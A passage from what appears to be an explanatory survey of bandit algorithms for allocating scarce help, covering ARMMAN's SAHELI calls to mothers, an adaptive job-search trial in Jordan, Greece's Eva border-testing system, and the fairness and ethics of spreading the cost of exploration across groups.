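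SAHELI had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025. Verma and colleagues mention follow-on research on monitoring mothers' vital signs in Uganda. *Learning to Call* reports a pilot with about 6,500 mothers in Kilkari, an Indian programme that sends voice messages to millions. The pilot replaced calls at random times with a bandit algorithm that learns when each mother is likely to answer the phone.

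### From listening to health

Listening is useful to ARMMAN only if it improves health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does with 34,453 mothers from three monthly intakes. They randomly split each intake in half. In one half, they used decision-focused learning to choose which mothers staff would call. In the other, they ran the same algorithm but made no calls, which gave them similar mothers for comparison.

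Listening rose by 3.6% in the group with calls and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. Interviewers, who did not know which group a mother belonged to, then asked 701 mothers from the first group and 850 from the second 23 questions about health and the programme. The published gains cover the first two intakes:

| Answer | Comparison group | Group with calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
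| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues and the 2026 review by Verma and colleagues both call all three differences significant, but the iron result misses the usual 5% threshold. With 23 questions, we would expect about one result below that threshold by chance. The third intake showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that those mothers already listened often enough to learn the main advice, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

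The survey counted an answer about birth weight as correct only if the weight was at least 2.5 kg, and 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. The study uses this question as a measure of knowledge, but the difference in correct answers may reflect heavier babies, chance, or differences between the groups.

The groups may well have differed because, of the mothers selected for a health worker's call, the researchers surveyed only the roughly 77% who answered. They could not remove the corresponding 23% from the comparison group, since nobody had phoned those mothers. Matching mothers by Whittle index helps, as does including only mothers who answered the survey call. But mothers who answer two calls from strangers may still be more likely to follow medical advice. The comparison in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) included mothers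 who had not answered. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, that study found positive trends but no conclusive effect. The evidence that the calls increase listening is much stronger than the evidence that they improve health.

### Mothers who get no call

Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023) report in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* that SAHELI could make 1,000 calls a week for about 20,000 new mothers a month, enough to call roughly one in five. The system mostly passed over mothers who were already listening. In the first week of the 2021 pilot, every call chosen by the algorithm went to a mother who had stopped listening, compared with 64% of calls made in order of enrolment.

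The algorithm also passed over mothers if it predicted that a call would not persuade them. In that first week, it chose mothers from only four clusters, all with a high predicted chance of success, while calling in order of enrolment reached mothers in 20 clusters. Mothers who had recently received a call also moved down the list. A first call brought back about 30% of mothers who had stopped listening, but a second call three weeks later brought back only 20%, so ARMMAN lengthened the minimum gap between calls to 12 weeks.

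The ranking does not seem to have worked against the poorest mothers. Mothers with no formal education made up 2.8% of enrolments but 5.5% of calls. Families earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of enrolments and almost 40% of calls. This matched ARMMAN's aims, although the algorithm had no instruction to favour these groups. Researchers could not check for caste or religion in the same way, because ARMMAN deliberately does not collect that data. Kilkari has no demographic data on its mothers, as *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) explains.

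SAHELI's largest exclusion happened before the ranking. It excluded mothers who had not listened to any message for six weeks, because many of those numbers were wrong or out of service. In Dasgupta and colleagues' trial, removing inactive mothers reduced the pool from 34,453 to 19,970. But a mother who has lost access to the family phone has the same listening record as a wrong number, and she may need help more than any of the mothers who were ranked.

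### Choosing which kind of help to give

SAHELI selects who gets a call. Other programmes offer something to everyone and have to find out which version works, so their scarce resource is the number of participants the operator can learn from.

Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann's *exploration sampling* (2021) is for an operator who wants to choose one version for everyone after the trial. It starts with the probability p that each version is the best, given the results so far. Thompson sampling assigns participants to versions in proportion to p, while exploration sampling assigns them in proportion to p × (1 − p). If three versions have a 90%, 8% and 2% chance of being the best, Thompson sampling gives them those shares of the next participants, and exploration sampling gives them 49%, 40% and 11%.

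Kasy and Sautmann's method never assigns more than half of the participants to the option that looks best so far, since more data on it would not show whether its closest rival is better. They tried the method on 10,000 phone numbers of Indian farmers, comparing six ways of inviting them to join an advice service. The version that performed best, a morning call with a text message an hour before, was used for 39% of the numbers and succeeded with 19% of those. The method maximises the quality of the final choice, even if more participants get an inferior version during the trial. It assumes that one farmer's invitation does not affect another's response, which is reasonable for a single phone call.

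Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, put more weight on the participants. They worked with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, to help 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians look for work in three Jordanian cities in 2019. Everyone received a small payment and a leaflet. Some also received one of three kinds of help: a cash grant of 65 dinars (about $92), information about interviews and workers' rights, or help planning a job search.

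The algorithm was designed to maximise the share of people in paid work six weeks later. It divided participants into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience, and estimated the best option for each group, drawing on results from other groups when a group had little data of its own. It assigned 20% of people by an equal lottery among the four options and the rest by Thompson sampling, which selects each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. If an option had a 60% chance of being best for a group, each new member had a 0.8 × 60% + 5% = 53% chance of receiving it. Every option had at least a 5% chance of being assigned. During the first six weeks, before any results arrived, each had a 25% chance.

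This minimum share limits how imprecise the estimates can become. Caria and colleagues calculated that the estimate for an option given to only 5% of participants would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, roughly twice that under an equal split. Assigning fewer people by lottery would let more people have the option that looked best, but would make the other options harder to evaluate.

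After six weeks, no option had a meaningful effect on average. Choosing the best option for each group raised employment by an estimated 1 percentage point (20%), but the estimate was imprecise. Four months after the grant, however, refugees' employment was 3.8 percentage points (70%) higher and their earnings were 65% higher. Jordanians' employment and earnings did not improve.

So the algorithm was maximising an outcome that the treatments barely changed. In a simulation that used employment after two months instead, it could have doubled the employment gains of an ordinary randomised trial. But waiting longer for each result means more people enrol before the algorithm can learn anything. An operator has to choose between an early measure that may be misleading and a better one that arrives too late for many participants.

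Caria and colleagues assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. In the French job-placement trial, part of the gain for men came at the expense of other job seekers. The Jordanian study could not detect such an effect because it had no untreated cities for comparison. It had fewer than 4,000 participants, so any loss to other job seekers would be thinly spread, but the 3.8 points could still overstate the benefit of giving the grant to every refugee.

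### Border tests in Greece

In summer 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with enough COVID-19 tests for only a fraction of them. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that in August and September Eva processed about 42,000 forms a day, one per household, and selected 16.7% of arriving households for testing.

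Each point of entry had its own daily budget of tests, so testing in Athens did not reduce the number of tests available in Rhodes. Eva sorted travellers into types, mainly by country and sometimes by region, and estimated each type's infection rate from recent results. It was designed to find as many asymptomatic infected travellers as possible over the whole season.

Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected and rates could rise suddenly, so Eva discarded results more than 16 days old. It therefore had to keep exploring, because always testing the types with the highest estimated rates would have left it with no recent data on the others. It gave each type a risk score based on the *Gittins index*, a predecessor of the Whittle index for arms that change only when chosen. The score rises with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it, so a type with few recent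 tests can outrank one with a slightly higher estimate. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so Eva accounted for pending tests to avoid testing the same uncertain type too heavily. Unlike the Jordanian algorithm, Eva did not reserve a fixed share of tests for exploration.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in August and September as random testing would have. No comparison group was tested at random, so they reweighted Eva's own results by each traveller's chance of being tested. In October, with fewer arrivals and about 31% of travellers tested, the ratio fell to 1.36. If there were enough tests for everyone, choosing whom to test would make no difference. In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as policies based on a country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests would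 have.

In Eva's model, testing one traveller does not change the chance that another arrives infected, which is a reasonable assumption over a day or two. But the tests were meant to protect other people in Greece, and the objective counts every infection found equally. An infected traveller going to a crowded resort counts the same as one going to an isolated house, although finding the first would probably prevent more infections.

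| Programme | What it maximises | Exploration | Assumption about spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAHELI | weeks in which mothers listen | none; learns from earlier trials | mothers do not affect one another |
| Exploration sampling | quality of the version chosen after the trial | no version gets more than half of participants | participants do not affect one another |
| Jordan | employment after six weeks | 20% by equal lottery | job seekers do not affect one another |
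| Eva | infected travellers found | extra weight for uncertain types | tests do not change other travellers' infection rates |

### Total benefit or a guaranteed share

All these objectives add up benefits regardless of who receives them. Suppose a programme has 120 calls to divide between two equally sized groups. Each call adds half a week of listening in group X and a tenth of a week in group Y, where many women share a phone.

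| Rule | Calls to X and Y | Weeks gained in X and Y | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 120 and 0 | 60 and 0 | 60 |
| Equal calls | 60 and 60 | 30 and 6 | 36 |
| Equal gains | 20 and 100 | 10 and 10 | 20 |

The argument for maximising the total benefit is that every call reserved for group Y takes a larger benefit away from someone in group X, who may be just as poor. The ARMMAN pilot suggests how large this loss can be. Calling mothers in order of enrolment gave everyone a turn regardless of how they were likely to respond, but prevented only about a sixth as many engagement drops as the algorithm's calls. A partial guarantee would reduce the total by less. If a fifth of the algorithm's calls had instead gone out in order of enrolment, and each kind of call had worked as well as before, the number of drops prevented would have fallen from 622 to about 518, or by 17%.

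The first argument for a guarantee is that the Whittle index measures how much a person responds to help, not how badly off they are. Women in group Y may respond less because they are poor or have little control over the phone, and a rule that gives them no calls adds to that disadvantage. The prediction that they will respond less may also be wrong, especially if few of them received calls in the past. A public programme arguably owes every eligible person some chance of help, as well as owing the public a good total benefit.

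*Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) sets a floor and a ceiling on each person's chance of help, and maximises total reward within those limits. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 80%, Ben would have an 80% chance of the nurse's call, and Ana and Cleo 10% each. The expected value of the first call would fall from 1.5 weeks to 1.26. These chances do not vary with a person's state, so Ben would keep his 80% even in weeks when he was already taking the medicine. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) reports experiments in which its fairness constraints reduced total benefit only slightly. The loss depends on how differently people respond, so it could be larger in some programmes.

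A guaranteed chance of help does not produce equal results, as the row for equal calls shows. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) therefore aims for equal outcomes between groups. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) objects that help can still be unfairly distributed within a group, and that the operator must know in advance who belongs to which group. To equalise outcomes across castes or religions, ARMMAN would have to collect data it has chosen not to hold. Guaranteeing every individual a minimum chance of help does not require data on group membership.

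In SAHELI, a quota by education or income would probably have changed little, because the ranking already favoured mothers with less schooling and lower incomes. Guaranteeing everyone on the list a minimum chance of a call would not have reached the silent mothers, who were never on it. ARMMAN could reach some of them by reserving a small share of calls for randomly chosen silent numbers. Many of those calls would go to dead lines, but ARMMAN would learn from the rest how many of the silent mothers wanted help and whether a call could bring them back.

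## How the cost of exploration falls on different groups

Exploration often burdens some people and benefits others, as random calls to ARMMAN's silent numbers would. If the people burdened come mostly from one region, age group or race, a policy can harm that group heavily even when its total regret is low. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, note that ethical guidelines for medical research call for an equitable distribution of burdens and benefits. Whether an unequal burden can be justified is an ethical question, but researchers can use mathematics to work out where the burden falls and how much would be lost by shifting it.

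### Group regret

*Group regret* is the part of the regret that falls on the members of one group. Let m(t) be the average reward of the best action available to the person who arrives in round t, and let μ(t) be the average reward of the action the policy chooses. Then

R_g(T) = the sum of m(t) − μ(t) over the rounds in which a member of group g arrives.

Suppose a hospital tries an inferior drug on 100 patients, and it lowers each patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. The total regret is 10 expected recoveries, whoever the patients are. If all 100 come from the northern district, the north's group regret is 10 and the south's is zero.

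Much of the work on "fairness in bandits" is about fairness between arms rather than between groups of people. It requires, for example, that a lender never pass over a better loan applicant for a worse one. That makes sense when the arms are people who want to be chosen, like the mothers in SAHELI. In the hospital, the arms are drugs, and a policy that is fair between drugs can still be unfair to patients. The hospital could use both drugs equally often and still give the worse one only to northerners.

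### Two groups and three drugs

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies *grouped bandits*, in which people arrive from several groups and the available arms depend on the group. Its simplest case has two groups and three arms. Suppose drug 1 is available to everyone and cures 50% of patients. Group A can also take drug 2, which cures 60%, and group B can take drug 3, which cures 90%. Each group makes up half of all patients. The hospital knows the cure rates of drugs 2 and 3 but not of drug 1.

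Drug 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but the hospital can discover this only by using it. For group A, it must rule out the possibility that drug 1 cures more than 60%. If the true rate were q, the chance that n patients would show a rate of about p is roughly e^(−n × D), where

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily data can tell two probabilities apart. To keep regret low over T patients, the hospital has to reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1/T, which takes n = ln T / D patients. The calculation for each group on its own is:

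- For group A, D(0.5, 0.6) = 0.0204, so the hospital must give drug 1 to about 49 × ln T patients. Each loses 0.1 of a cure, for a regret of 4.9 × ln T.
- For group B, D(0.5, 0.9) = 0.511, so about 2 × ln T patients are enough. Each loses 0.4 of a cure, for a regret of 0.78 × ln T.

If the hospital pools the results, 49 × ln T patients are enough for both groups, because evidence that drug 1 cures less than 60% also shows that it cures less than 90%. The plan with the least regret takes them all from group A, where each trial loses 0.1 of a cure instead of 0.4. Total regret is then 4.9 × ln T. Group B has no regret, and group A has the same regret it would have had without group B.

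With a million patients, ln T is 13.8. The plan that loses the fewest cures gives drug 1 to about 677 patients from group A and loses 68 cures. Without pooling, group B would have needed 27 trial patients of its own and lost 11 cures. Pooling therefore saves 11 cures, all in group B.

These totals don't show the burden on each person, which depends heavily on the size of the group. If 500,000 people in group A were learning alone, about 643 of them would take drug 1, or roughly one in 800. In a group of 1,000, the formula gives 338, or about one in three. The formula is only a rough guide for a group this small, but the comparison shows why small groups stand to gain most from other people's data.

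### Why the lowest total regret can leave a group with no gain

Baek and Farias prove that the example follows a general rule. They define a group's gain as how much pooling reduces its regret below the lowest it could achieve alone. If one group's best available arm is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret gives that group no gain. The group with the best available arm incurs almost no regret from exploring the arms it shares. The theorem assumes normally distributed rewards, which would change the two counts in the example to 200 × ln T and 12.5 × ln T, but the reasoning is the same.

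KL-UCB, a standard algorithm, produces this outcome without being programmed to favour a group. It gives each arm an *upper confidence bound*, the highest average reward that is still plausible given the data, and chooses the available arm with the highest bound. The bound for drug 1 rises slowly while nobody takes the drug. Once it passes 60%, the next patient from group A receives drug 1, and the new result usually lowers the bound again. The bound therefore almost never reaches 90%, the level at which a patient from group B would receive the drug.

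Pooling leaves group A no worse off in this example, since it would have run the same trials anyway. The complaint is that group A does all the work and gets none of the benefit. But a group can gain nothing from pooling without being exploited. If drug 1 cured 70% of patients, it would be the best drug for group A, whose members would take it for their own benefit. Group B would then learn from them without making anyone worse off. Group A would gain nothing, but only because group B cannot take drug 2 and so has no useful information to offer.

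### The Nash bargaining solution

To divide the saving more fairly, Baek and Farias use a theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It sets four conditions for a fair agreement:

- No other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- Parties in identical positions receive identical gains.
- Changing the units in which one party's gain is measured does not change the agreement.
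- Ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.

The only agreement that meets all four conditions is the one with the largest product of the parties' gains. In the drug example, suppose the hospital moves b × ln T of the trials from group A to group B. Group A then gains 0.1b × ln T, and group B gains (0.78 − 0.4b) × ln T. The product of these gains is largest when b = 0.78/0.8, or about 0.98.

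| Plan (all figures × ln T) | Trials on A | Trials on B | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.90 | 0.78 | 5.68 |
| Lowest total regret | 49.0 | 0 | 4.90 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Nash solution | 48.0 | 1.0 | 4.80 | 0.39 | 5.19 |

At the Nash solution, moving a few more trials to group B would raise A's gain by the same percentage as it lowered B's. Group A still supplies 98% of the trial patients, because each trial moved to group B saves 0.1 of a cure in group A and loses 0.4 in group B. With a million patients, group A saves 1.4 cures, group B keeps 5.4 of its original saving of 11, and the other 4 are lost.

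A real hospital would not know the cure rates it needs for this calculation. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair"), estimates them as it goes. Each time a patient arrives, it does the following:

1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound for each group.
2. It uses the current estimates to calculate the Nash solution, which gives each group a target share of the trials of each inferior arm. In the example, group B's target for drug 1 is 2%.
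3. It looks for an arm from step 1 that the patient can take and that the patient's group has tried no more than its target share of the time. If there is one, the patient receives it.
4. Otherwise, the patient receives the available arm with the best average result so far.

Baek and Farias prove that PF-UCB reaches the Nash solution in the long run. They also simulated 3,000 rounds with average rewards of 0 for the shared arm and 0.5 and 0.7 for the groups' own arms. Under KL-UCB, the better-off group's regret stopped growing after about 200 rounds. PF-UCB divided the burden between the groups and raised total regret by 4.7%.

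### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the fraction of the total saving from pooling that the Nash solution gives up. In the drug example, the cheapest plan saves 0.78 × ln T and the Nash solution saves 0.49 × ln T, so the price is 37.5%. For G groups, Baek and Farias prove that it is at most

1 − r × (2√G − 1)/G.

Each group's maximum gain is the most it could gain without leaving another group worse off than it would be alone. The ratio r is the smallest maximum gain divided by the largest. Group A could gain at most 0.2 × ln T and group B 0.78 × ln T, so r is 0.25 and the bound is 77%. A stronger bound of 50% applies here because every arm is available either to all groups or to only one.

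The typical price may be much lower. In random simulations where each group had a 50% chance of access to each arm, the median price fell from 7% with three groups to 1.5% with 50. But in simulations where one group had access to every arm and the others had only two each, the median rose from 33% with three groups to 52% with 50.

*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) instead aims to minimize the largest group regret. In the drug example, this would mean moving trials to group B until both groups had a regret of 3.92 × ln T. Group B's regret would then be five times what it would be alone, and the total of 7.84 × ln T would be higher than with no pooling. Because the rule compares the groups' regrets only with each other, and not with what each group's regret would have been alone, it can give a group a good reason to leave.

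Blanchard and Goyal's algorithm, Col-UCB, divides trials among the groups when an arm might still be best for some of them, and assigns fewer trials to groups for which that arm looks clearly worse. They prove it is close to optimal after any number of rounds, whereas Baek and Farias's results hold only in the long run.

Their theorems also show how much pooling can help in the worst case. If all groups have the same arms and each chooses once per round, quadrupling the number of groups halves the largest group regret. If the groups' arms only partly overlap, halving it can take eight times as many groups, and the improvement may not begin until about √T groups share each arm, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 groups.

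### Warfarin doses

Baek and Farias applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. They used records of about 5,700 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The algorithm uses features such as age, weight and genetic variants to choose a low, medium or high dose, and the reward is 1 if the dose is right. Baek and Farias grouped the patients first by race and then by age, and calculated each group's long-run regret.

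| Group | Regret alone | Regret under lowest-total plan | Regret under Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 or over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Gains are given as multiples of ln T, as in the drug example. Under the plan with the lowest total regret, pooling removes more than 90% of the regret of races A and B but only 10% of race C's. The Nash solution more than triples race C's gain, from 7.6 to 24.6, and reduces the total gain by only 0.8%. Most of race C's increase comes from race B, whose gain falls by 29%. For the age groups, the Nash solution raises the gain of patients under 70 by only 18% and reduces the total gain by about 6%.

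The Nash solution still leaves large differences, since race A avoids all of its regret and race C avoids only 31%. Baek and Farias also didn't test the doses on patients. They fitted a linear model to the records, assumed it was exactly right, and calculated what would happen as the number of patients grew without limit. The small loss from fairness therefore depends on that model and might be larger in a real trial.

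An algorithm that follows the Nash solution also needs data on each patient's race, even if race isn't needed to choose the best dose. Two patients with the same medical features can then have different chances of getting an experimental dose because of their race.

### Groups that overlap

People usually belong to several groups at once. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) studies recommenders that serve such people. It measures a group's regret against the best fixed set of recommendations for the whole group, so regret can be negative if the system tailors its choices to smaller subgroups.

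The paper first considers a system that ignores groups entirely. Suppose two thirds of readers like only crime novels, one third like only poetry, and the system can recommend one book at a time. If it can't tell readers apart, its best strategy is to always recommend crime, which fails a third of them. Better data on the books would not help, so this loss is not a cost of exploration. It grows in proportion to the number of readers, whereas exploration costs in the drug example grow only logarithmically.

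Learning separately for every combination of groups solves this problem, but ten groups can form 1,024 combinations, and rare ones provide little data. Ling and Ziani therefore propose two methods that, for ten groups, keep only 11 sets of estimates, one for each group and one for everybody. They tested these in simulations based on ratings from Goodreads, a book site, and BoardGameGeek, a board game site. The two methods could do better than separate learning when people in a combination liked much the same things as the groups they belonged to, but did worse when their tastes differed, as they might if young poetry readers didn't like what other young people or other poetry readers read.

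### When a majority makes a minority worse off

In the drug example, pooling neither helped nor harmed group A. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) ask whether a group can end up worse off because others are present. They compare a minority's regret when an algorithm serves everybody with its regret when the same algorithm serves the minority alone, and call the difference the *group externality*.

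One example is a navigation app that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach both. The drivers with a choice are therefore 0.25% of the total, and only they can have regret. The bridges differ in average reward by 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers.

The app uses LinUCB, a common algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as more data is collected on that option. The table shows the bonus's approximate size for a million drivers, using the smallest bonus that Raghavan and colleagues' theorem allows.

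| Drivers the app serves | Trips over top bridge | Trips over bottom bridge | Bonus, top | Bonus, bottom | Where drivers with a choice go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 950,000 | 50,000 | 0.008 | 0.033 | bottom |
| Minority only | 2,500 at most | 47,500 | at least 0.149 | 0.034 | top |

The true difference between the bridges is only 0.001, so the bonuses determine the route. If the top bridge is better, the majority's presence leads the app to send minority drivers over the bottom one. Raghavan and colleagues prove that minority regret is then of order √T, whereas it would stay below a constant if the app served the minority alone. If the bottom bridge is better, these two results swap, so the majority's presence helps the minority.

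The harm in this example is small. Even if all 2,500 drivers with a choice take the wrong bridge, they lose 0.001 each, or 2.5 in total. With 100 million drivers, the total is 25. The constant regret in the favourable cases is mostly due to luck, since LinUCB sends drivers to the bridge with less data whether or not that bridge is better.

A difference of 1/√T is too small for data from T drivers to show reliably which bridge is better. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of order √T, even if it ignores the majority's data. Therefore, no algorithm can always match the better of LinUCB's two results, with and without the majority.

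Baek and Farias reply that the harm depends on fixing the number of drivers, T, in advance. The bridges differ by 1/√T, so each value of T gives a different pair of bridges. If the bridges stay the same while the number of drivers grows, the app eventually learns which bridge is better, and the majority's presence can only help. If the bridges differ by 0.001, the gap between LinUCB's bonuses shrinks to that size after about a billion drivers. The minority may have lost about 2,500 by then, but its loss almost stops growing. Baek and Farias divide regret by ln T and let T grow without limit, so any loss that stops growing counts as zero.

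Both results are correct. Raghavan and colleagues' applies to a service with too few users to detect a small difference, and Baek and Farias's to one that runs long enough to detect it. A city with a million drivers would be in the first situation. Long-run harm may also be possible in more complicated problems. In the linear model they used for warfarin, Baek and Farias could not rule out that the policy with the lowest total regret leaves a group worse off than it would be alone, so they had to assume it does not in order to prove their bound on the price of fairness.

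### Learning without deliberate exploration

If an algorithm could learn enough without deliberate exploration, no one would have to receive an action that looks worse for them just to help it learn. A *greedy* algorithm always chooses the action that currently looks best for the person it is serving. It can fail badly if unlucky early results lead it to abandon a good action permanently, but Raghavan and colleagues show that sufficiently varied data prevent this.

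Suppose an article's click rate on a news site depends on its mix of sport and politics. If every article covers only one of the two, a greedy algorithm may stop showing politics and learn nothing more about it. But if articles mix the subjects in different proportions, the algorithm keeps learning about both, even when it picks articles that are mostly about one. For example, if an article that is 60% sport gets clicks from 34% of readers and one that is 40% sport gets clicks from 36%, the algorithm can calculate that pure sport would get 30% and pure politics 40%.

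Raghavan and colleagues represent this variety by adding a small random amount to every feature of every option. They assume that rewards depend linearly on the features and that the algorithm receives data in batches. They prove that each large enough batch contains enough information to simulate what any other algorithm would have observed, so the greedy algorithm's average regret is close to that of the best possible algorithm for the same problem, apart from factors that grow slowly with T. Under further technical conditions, this regret grows no faster than about the cube root of T. Kannan and colleagues had previously shown only that it grows no faster than about the square root of T.

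The same conditions almost eliminate the harm to minorities. A greedy algorithm that serves everybody gives the minority nearly the lowest regret that any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority's data. This is consistent with the result about bridges, because a trip over one bridge gives no information about the other. The guarantee weakens as the random variation shrinks. Halving its size makes the required batches four times as large, and the algorithm cannot use a batch's data until the batch is complete.

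People sometimes explore for their own benefit. A shopper who expects to use a website ten times has a reason to try something new on the first visit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model people who each make a short series of choices and learn from those who came before. Each person has some reason to explore, but the group typically explores too little, and regret grows in proportion to time. Shoppers stop experimenting when too few visits remain for it to be worthwhile to them, even if thousands of later shoppers would benefit, so someone else has to arrange the exploration.

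### Free riding

In the drug example, group B benefits from group A's trials because of how the hospital's policy assigns them. When people or organisations choose for themselves, they can deliberately take advantage of others' trials. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares a learner who relies only on personal experience with a *free rider* who watches that learner. The self-reliant learner's regret must grow logarithmically with time, while the free rider's can stay below a constant.

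Free riding can require little information. Suppose two diners have the same tastes, and one tries restaurants using a standard algorithm. The other can go wherever the first has eaten most often, without knowing whether the first enjoyed the meals. This works if the first diner is very unlikely to keep eating at bad restaurants, but low average regret does not guarantee this. Jung and colleagues describe a learner who occasionally spends a long period on the option that looks worst. These periods become longer but rarer, so the learner's average regret still grows only logarithmically. The free rider copies the mistake on a large scale, and their regret grows in proportion to time.

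If tastes differ, the free rider needs to know both the other diners' tastes and how much they enjoyed their meals. For example, a diner who sees someone return to a restaurant that serves very spicy food cannot tell whether to follow without knowing if that person likes spice. A free rider who knows both can combine several people's experiences, provided that the free rider's own tastes are a mixture of those people's tastes.

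If everyone prefers to free ride, too little exploration takes place. Hospitals that share treatment results could face this problem, since each would rather let the others experiment. *Individual rationality* is the condition that nobody does worse by joining than by learning alone. *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025) proposes Balanced-ETC, an algorithm that keeps each participant's regret no higher than the limit for a standard algorithm working alone. Participants can also choose which results to share.

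Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, go further by making access to information the reward for exploring. They point out that without such a scheme, nobody may share anything, or one participant may do all the exploring while the rest watch. Neither situation corrects itself, because no participant can do better by changing course alone. In each round of their scheme, called CAOS, the participants do the following:

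1. Each works out whether staying in the group is worth more than learning alone, and leaves permanently if it is not.
2. Those who stay take the action that the shared algorithm assigns to them.
3. They show one another which action they took.
4. Those who followed the assignment exchange their results, and the others receive nothing.

The order of the last two steps matters because, if participants exchanged results first, one of them could take the action that already looked best, collect everyone else's findings and then leave. Barnea and colleagues prove that no participant gains by breaking the rules while the others follow them. With m participants and a suitable algorithm, each one's regret is lower than if it learned alone by a factor of about √m, so 100 hospitals would each have about a tenth of the regret.

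The scheme assumes that participants can verify one another's actions and results. It also relies on the threat of exclusion, which works only on those who will need the information later. A hospital that treats patients every week therefore has a reason to stay in the group, while a patient who takes a drug once has nothing to gain from the next round of results.

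## When it is right to experiment on some people for the benefit of others

Giving one patient an uncertain treatment for the sake of later patients needs a moral justification. The usual one has four premises:

- Other people will benefit from what the experiment teaches.
- Nobody yet knows which option is better.
- A lottery gives everyone the same chance of the worse option.
- The risk is small, or the participants have accepted it.

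According to this argument, if all four premises are true, the experiment wrongs nobody, including the people who turn out to have had the worse option. Each premise can fail when a system learns from a whole population.

### Who benefits

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979 after the exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, is still the standard American statement of research ethics. Its principle of justice concerns who benefits from research and who bears its burdens. The report warns researchers not to choose people because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and not to rely on groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

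ARMMAN's trials meet this standard fairly easily, because the mothers who benefit later resemble the ones who took part. A price test may not meet it, because if a shop learns that customers will accept higher egg prices, the shop gains and later customers pay more.

Participants also bear risk for nobody's benefit when spillovers make a trial's result wrong, as in the job-coaching example.

### When the evidence starts to favour one option

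*Equipoise* is medical researchers' term for genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty that matters is disagreement among experts, so a doctor with a private hunch may still enrol patients. Chien and colleagues point out that even this expert disagreement can be in doubt when a large trial starts, because the treatment has usually done well in smaller trials.

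One trial gave the drug AZT to 239 pregnant women with HIV and a placebo to 238. Tests found the virus in 16 newborns in the AZT group and 52 in the placebo group. Researchers later calculated that an adaptive trial, which assigns more patients to the treatment that is doing better, could have spared 11 newborns from infection with little loss of statistical efficiency.

But equipoise is harder to claim in an adaptive trial, because its operator learns which treatment is probably better while still assigning some people to the other. Suppose ten patients receive each of two drugs, and eight recover on the new drug and five on the old one. If the drugs had seemed equally promising beforehand, there is now a 91% chance that the new one is better. Thompson sampling would give the new drug to about 91% of the next patients and the old drug, which is probably worse, to the other 9%. The adaptive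 trial still does less harm than an equal lottery, which would give the old drug to half of them.

The operator can reply that results from 20 patients would not convince other doctors. That reply is fair for a small medical trial but weak for a website that can collect a million results in a day. Continued exploration is easier to defend when the facts keep changing, as infection rates did among travellers to Greece.

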